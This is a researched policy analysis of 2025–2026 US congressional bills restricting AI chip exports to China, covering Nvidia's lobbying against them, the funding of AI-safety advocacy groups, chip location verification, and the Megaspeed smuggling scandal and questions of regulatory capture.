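A queue also stops restraining exports once supply is ample. It could fail even sooner for a chip like the H20, which Nvidia made for China and which few Americans would want to buy. Limits on those sales would then depend largely on the rule about backlogs for "comparable" chips, and GAIN left the Commerce Department to decide how to measure a backlog. An administration that wanted to allow the sales could have chosen a method that made backlogs look small.

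The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales made the scarcity argument one of the conditions for selling, by requiring exporters to show that American customers would not go short. The Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), says that the rule incorporated GAIN's core principles. The government then approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China.

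### A ban, with a role for Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the best chips applies however many Nvidia can make, so the bill doesn't have this weakness. Banks introduced the Senate version in April 2026, with Warren and four other senators as cosponsors, and presented it as writing Trump's own prohibition into law. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) says that the best chips would not reach adversaries "under any circumstances". For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer would not support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work. The bill would also speed up exports by trusted American companies to allies.

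By July the ban had a time limit, which senators had cut from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted. The July version also borrowed from GAIN by requiring the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before licensing weaker chips, that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert the world's chipmaking capacity.

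*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the version under negotiation in December would give Congress more power by allowing it 30 days to block a license for advanced chips that the ban does not cover. This power is probably weaker than it sounds. If blocking a license takes a joint resolution, as blocking an arms sale does, the president can veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

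The ban itself would change little at first, since the administration already keeps Blackwell chips out of China. Supporters want it because it would prevent the administration from reversing that policy. The administration could plausibly do so, since it was considering a version of Blackwell for China when ARI wrote its letter in September 2025. A ban enacted in December 2026 would expire in mid-2028. H200 sales would still be allowed case by case.

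ARI's public case for OVERWATCH is again about competition. Carson said that American leadership was at risk if competitors could get the best chips, and ARI warned in its announcement that the chips could accelerate China's military modernization. Senators argue in similar terms. Banks calls AI an arms race whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Warren told the committee in December that she wanted to rein in AI development, but that whatever one thought of AI regulation, nobody should let the Chinese military use American AI. Senators can accept this argument without agreeing about AI risk, which may be why the advocates lead with it.

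### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Bans and queues work only on companies that apply for licenses. It is hard to estimate how many chips reach China without a license, because the people who know have reason to hide it. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

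The $1 billion in ARI's letter offers a rough check on this. If a smuggled chip sold for $30,000 to $60,000, that sum would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. A year of smuggling at the same pace would total 67,000 to 133,000 chips, a little below Grunewald and Fist's middle figure but well inside their range. The prices are an assumption, however, and the reports gave $1 billion as a minimum.

Nobody now disputes that smuggling happens. Huang acknowledged it to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He thought it occurred after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, when the buyers were no longer Nvidia's customers.

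The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of chips beyond that point. Of the six bills, it is closest to the chip tracking that Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hidden stocks of chips matter to people who fear a rogue AI project as well as to those who fear the Chinese army, so this bill serves the safety argument more directly than GAIN does.

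One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways.

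Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and the server is there too. A reply from Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply that arrives in two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometers. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key and putting it in another machine.

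Location checks have limits. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, the authorities can see that it has stopped responding and that something may be wrong, but not where the chip has gone. The checks also have no effect on renting, because a chip that a Chinese company uses over the internet from a data center in Malaysia is still at the location listed in its paperwork.

The bill might not lead to location checks at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among roughly four kinds of safeguard, including "periodic on-site audits." Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors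 make surprise visits. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which is longer than the May 2025 version allowed and a long time for people who expect AI to become dangerous within months.

Nvidia has objected mainly on cybersecurity grounds. In August 2025 it argued against building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips, since hackers and hostile governments might find and use them. This is a good argument against remote shutdown. It is much weaker against checks that only verify a chip's location, although any added software can have flaws and someone has to keep the keys secure. Nvidia could also lose sales, because foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to Americans. The Chinese government had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20.

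Nvidia has since weakened its objection. Huang told the senators that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps verify the identity and location of chips, but warned that not every customer or country would accept it. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the law should require such checks and who should run them.

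The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would address the same problem more cheaply, through a worldwide program that rewards people who report smuggling to the Commerce Department. An informant inside a reseller could reveal what a timing check misses, such as where a disconnected chip went.

### Chipmaking machines and rented chips

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It addresses an objection to all the other bills, which is that denying China American chips encourages it to make its own. China would find that much harder if it could not buy or maintain the machines. ARI makes this argument, warning that Chinese production could cancel out the security benefits of the chip controls.

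The most important machines are not American, so the December version would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators also replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

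The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export law to rented chips. The Commerce Department has since acted without it, through a November rule on rentals. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. But a rule is easier to reverse than a law, and the December version of OVERWATCH includes its own provisions on remote access.

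### From GAIN's defeat to the December 2026 defense bill

GAIN passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the defense bill. Nvidia lobbied against it, and the negotiators who merged the House and Senate versions left it out of the text they released on December 7. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

Supporters tried the same route in 2026 with different bills. By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act with significant bipartisan support, and senior senators had added all three to a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. But the defense bill was in trouble. Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version that month by only 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion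 defense bill*.

The scandal over Huang revived the effort. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

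In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. The story appeared before the hearing, so his estimate probably doesn't reflect Scott's support. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in the same story that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted the military spending.

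As of December 4, 2026, the package contained OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. GAIN, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and the Remote Access Security Act were not among the bills Scott had approved. Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. GAIN had been removed at this same stage a year earlier.

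## Nvidia's "doomer" charge, the groups' funding and the claim of capture

Nvidia says that people with an irrational fear of AI are behind the export bills, while its critics say that the company got the US government to put chip sales ahead of national security.

### What Nvidia said about "doomers"

In Silicon Valley slang, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity. The label is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement almost two decades old that tries to work out how donations and careers can help the most people. Some of its members concluded that they should protect humanity from AI.

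Nvidia brought the word "doomer" into the fight over the GAIN AI Act in September 2025. In the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, its best-known phrase, "doomer science fiction", described the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, not GAIN. Nvidia's complaint about GAIN was that "pundits" were "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". By October, its lobbying presented the bill itself as left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers. Nvidia had as much as $50 billion in potential AI chip sales to China at stake over the following year.

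The comparison with the Diffusion Rule had some basis. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that GAIN would have revived key features of that rule. One of GAIN's clauses required licenses for chips going to many countries.

"Doomer" is a poor description of the bill's sponsors, though. They included the Republicans Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. Banks defended GAIN on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment". In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, he said the company's opposition and the millions it was spending on lobbying made him suspicious. This reply is weak because a company that would have to delay its sales has an obvious reason to object,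 and Banks's suspicion has no bearing on who had promoted the bill.

Nvidia was partly right on that point. GAIN's supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organization is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

### Who pays for the campaign

It is hard to tell how much of the groups' money comes from effective altruists, because American law lets advocacy nonprofits such as ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund keep their donors' names private. Some donors do publish their grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, lists about $10 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. That money went to the research nonprofit, not its lobbying arm, but it connects the organization to the movement Nvidia had in mind.

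ARI's best-documented connection is to Anthropic, through ARI's president, Brad Carson. In late 2025 Carson helped found Public First, a political network that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The network includes super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic staff have donated to the network, and in February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to its nonprofit arm. ARI supported GAIN before those gifts, so they can't explain that support. But by the time ARI was campaigning for the 2026 bills, Carson was also helping to lead a network with a large donation from Anthropic, which stood to gain from the bills.

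Anthropic has also lobbied directly for the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In February 2026, just after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Warren announced that she and Banks would introduce a bill restricting chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Other leading AI developers had made no formal public statement on GAIN. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Chris MacKenzie of ARI explained their silence by saying that Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line," but he offered no example. The same article mentions a suspicion that Anthropic can risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

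The complaints about Transformer concern its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had raised concerns about Tarbell, and that the news site Semafor had described possible conflicts of interest in Tarbell's fellowships, which place journalists in newsrooms. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy". David Sacks, then at the White House, and people associated with super PACs funded by the AI industry quickly amplified the Semafor article.

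These complaints were about the fellowships, not Transformer's writing on chips. Transformer also doesn't behave like an outlet that protects Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that a draft bill the company had been circulating seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Transformer and its publisher may still share an outlook on AI, but Hashim states his views openly.

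Safety advocates are no longer the underfunded side in AI politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that by October 2026 the super PAC had reported a quarter without new donations, while safety PACs had become a major source of campaign money. That contest was mostly about AI regulation in general, so the totals are weak evidence of how much anyone spent on chip policy.

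### Whether the groups hid their reasons

In its letter to the Senate about GAIN, ARI based its argument on scarcity and competition and left out catastrophic risk. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, likewise described the bill to Transformer as "America First, for AI". This lends some support to Nvidia's charge. But the groups had hardly kept their concerns secret. The Center for AI Safety states its mission publicly, and its director had published a plan for tracking AI chips six months before the letter.

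ARI works on many issues besides catastrophe, and Carson may well believe that chips matter mainly because they help the American economy. McGrail, by contrast, works for an organization that exists to reduce AI's largest risks, so an "America First" argument is further from its central purpose.

Concern about chip shortages was not ARI's only reason for supporting export controls, since in 2026 it backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which bans sales of the best chips to China even when Americans have plenty. Its other reasons need not have included fear of AGI, because wanting the United States to stay ahead of China would explain the same choices.

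Nvidia was not fully open either. In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the company had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the Chip Security Act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America. The industry opposed the bill at the time. Nvidia had publicly revealed its own location technology in December 2025, however, so this was not much of a secret. MacKenzie recommended taking Nvidia's claims about supply "with a grain of salt" because the company had earlier denied that smugglers were taking its chips to China. Jensen Huang has since told the Senate that smugglers are taking Nvidia chips there.

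Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can redo Chris McGuire's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, because he used published plans and public estimates. Nvidia's claim that making H20s didn't reduce its supply of other chips depends on production data that only Nvidia and its suppliers have. McGrail doubted the claim because the chips share components and factories. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to want to see those data, but it doesn't make the claim false. Likewise, an effective altruist's donation doesn't affect whether a chip sale would narrow the American lead.

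### What would show capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates instead of the public. Warren came close to alleging this when she opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026. She said Huang had spent years raising profits by putting national security at risk, and asked "why our government let him do that", according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

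Lobbying followed by a favorable decision doesn't show capture, since a company can persuade officials who are still trying to serve the public. The evidence would be much stronger if officials had overruled their own experts because Nvidia asked them to, or had been lenient about smuggling to protect its sales.

### The lobbying and the decisions that followed

Huang did have access to Trump and Congress. Transformer notes that the Trump administration reversed its position on the H20 in 2025 after he lobbied at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he met Trump and members of Congress in Washington in early December 2025 and criticized both GAIN and state AI laws. Within a week, congressional negotiators had left GAIN out of the defense bill and Trump had announced the H200 sales.

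The meeting probably didn't decide GAIN's fate, although the timing looks bad. Lawmakers were already backing away from the bill, and Sacks had been urging Republican senators to drop it since September, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin Gump. If Huang changed the administration's mind about GAIN, he did so months before the meeting.

The most detailed allegation about lobbying concerns Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, from December 2026, reports that he helped run a lobbying effort that cost nearly $10.5 million and spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Teter also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, where he was a longtime board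 member.

The whole $10.5 million should not be treated as Nvidia's own spending. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's in-house team reported $4.97 million for 2025 and that the filings do not account for $3.7 million of the CBS total. The discrepancy matters less than it seems, because $5 million is about one ten-thousandth of the $50 billion that Nvidia hoped to earn in China, and daily conversations with a cabinet secretary are worth more than most advertising. According to CBS News' headline, the campaign overruled national security concerns. Records showing that officials set aside their staff's objections at Teter's request would be strong evidence of capture.

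The government also made several decisions that Nvidia disliked. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and kept Blackwell chips out of China. In October 2025 the Senate easily passed GAIN. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the passage a setback for the industry's efforts to block it. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that Nvidia controlled chip policy, and the Senate vote makes that claim especially weak for Congress. The tighter rules of November 2026 are weaker evidence because officials issued them during a scandal.

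### Megaspeed and the enforcement record

That scandal concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive matters for exports because US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not know she might be a Chinese asset.

Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* compiles the public record and marks which parts come from unnamed officials. According to those officials, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet. When they forwarded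 the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which took over the case.

These events are weaker evidence of capture than they first appear. It is troubling if a company under scrutiny reached investigators with their boss's permission. But the investigators refused the meeting, their boss backed them in writing, and the case moved to the Justice Department, which can bring criminal charges. The department confirmed on November 17, 2026, that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but had announced no charges by December 1.

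The delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to explain. Senator Cotton raised the company with Lutnick in a letter dated October 13, 2025 (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, until 13 months later (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Singapore's government had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received little. When reporters asked about Lutnick's part in the blacklisting, Trump said, "He might have delayed it". The criminal investigation could be an innocent reason for the delay, because investigators sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but Cotton's letter shows that Megaspeed already knew it was attracting attention.

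The most serious accusation involves more than this one case. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports insiders' allegations that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that department investigators turned to the FBI instead. If documents or named witnesses support these allegations, they would be the kind of evidence that shows capture. Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

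### Huang's return and his denials

Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, the same day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed. According to Mollman and Feldman, he told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was away and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return. Governments rarely help the head of a company they regulate get his job back. This shows how close the administration was to Huang personally, but it came almost a year after the H200 decision, so it can't explain that decision.

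At the hearing Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules, and said he believed it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million in Nvidia chips after the cutoff.

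Both could be true, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers, and Megaspeed could have bought from one of them or from another intermediary. In that case the cutoff happened but had little effect. Warren accused Huang of lying to Congress after questioning him about his earlier claim to have counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed.

Documents could settle what Nvidia knew. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which Commerce may have warned the company. If the government told Nvidia that Megaspeed was diverting chips and the sales continued, that would seriously weaken Huang's defense. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This counts in their favor, but the statement came from an administration that had just helped Huang return, and the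 Megaspeed investigation was still open. Even if Nvidia misled the government, that alone would not mean the company had captured it.

### Explanations that do not need capture

Sacks wanted the world, including China, to depend on American chips, and on that view Nvidia's profits are only a side effect. Officials who believed the White House's high forecast of Huawei's production also had a reason to allow the H200 sales, even if they had never met Huang.

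Trade talks with Beijing are another possible explanation. Akin Gump notes that the administration was concerned GAIN would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. In July 2025, Lutnick had said that resuming H20 sales to China was part of an agreement over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. If so, the government was allowing Nvidia's sales in exchange for something it wanted from China.

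Some independent experts also oppose strict controls. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill could have damaged the US lead in AI it was meant to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, has long favored narrow controls with firm enforcement. It argues that broad controls send customers to foreign competitors and cost American chipmakers revenue they would spend on research.

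All these explanations fit the H200 decision about as well as capture does, so enforcement is a better test. Sacks's strategy gives no reason to tolerate smuggling, and ITIF's position depends on punishing it. If officials did let smuggling cases lapse, the main explanations left are capture, ordinary incompetence and a wish to avoid upsetting Beijing during negotiations.

### How the safety side told the story

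Hashim treated the scandal mainly as a matter of honesty and national security. In Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published the day after the hearing, he called Huang's performance "abysmal" and predicted many more hearings once Democrats took control of Congress in January. He discussed the suspected diversion of chips, Huang's security clearance and Warren's accusation, but did not mention AGI risk.

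In the lead item of the same issue, Hashim praised a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act, partly because it would let a federal agency limit how fast AI companies' models become more capable. He could have argued that such limits are harder to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, but he did not connect the two subjects.

ARI had also appealed to competitiveness before the scandal. In its July 2026 announcement about the chip measures in the Senate's defense bill, Rocco called them a step toward "protecting America's competitive edge in AI".
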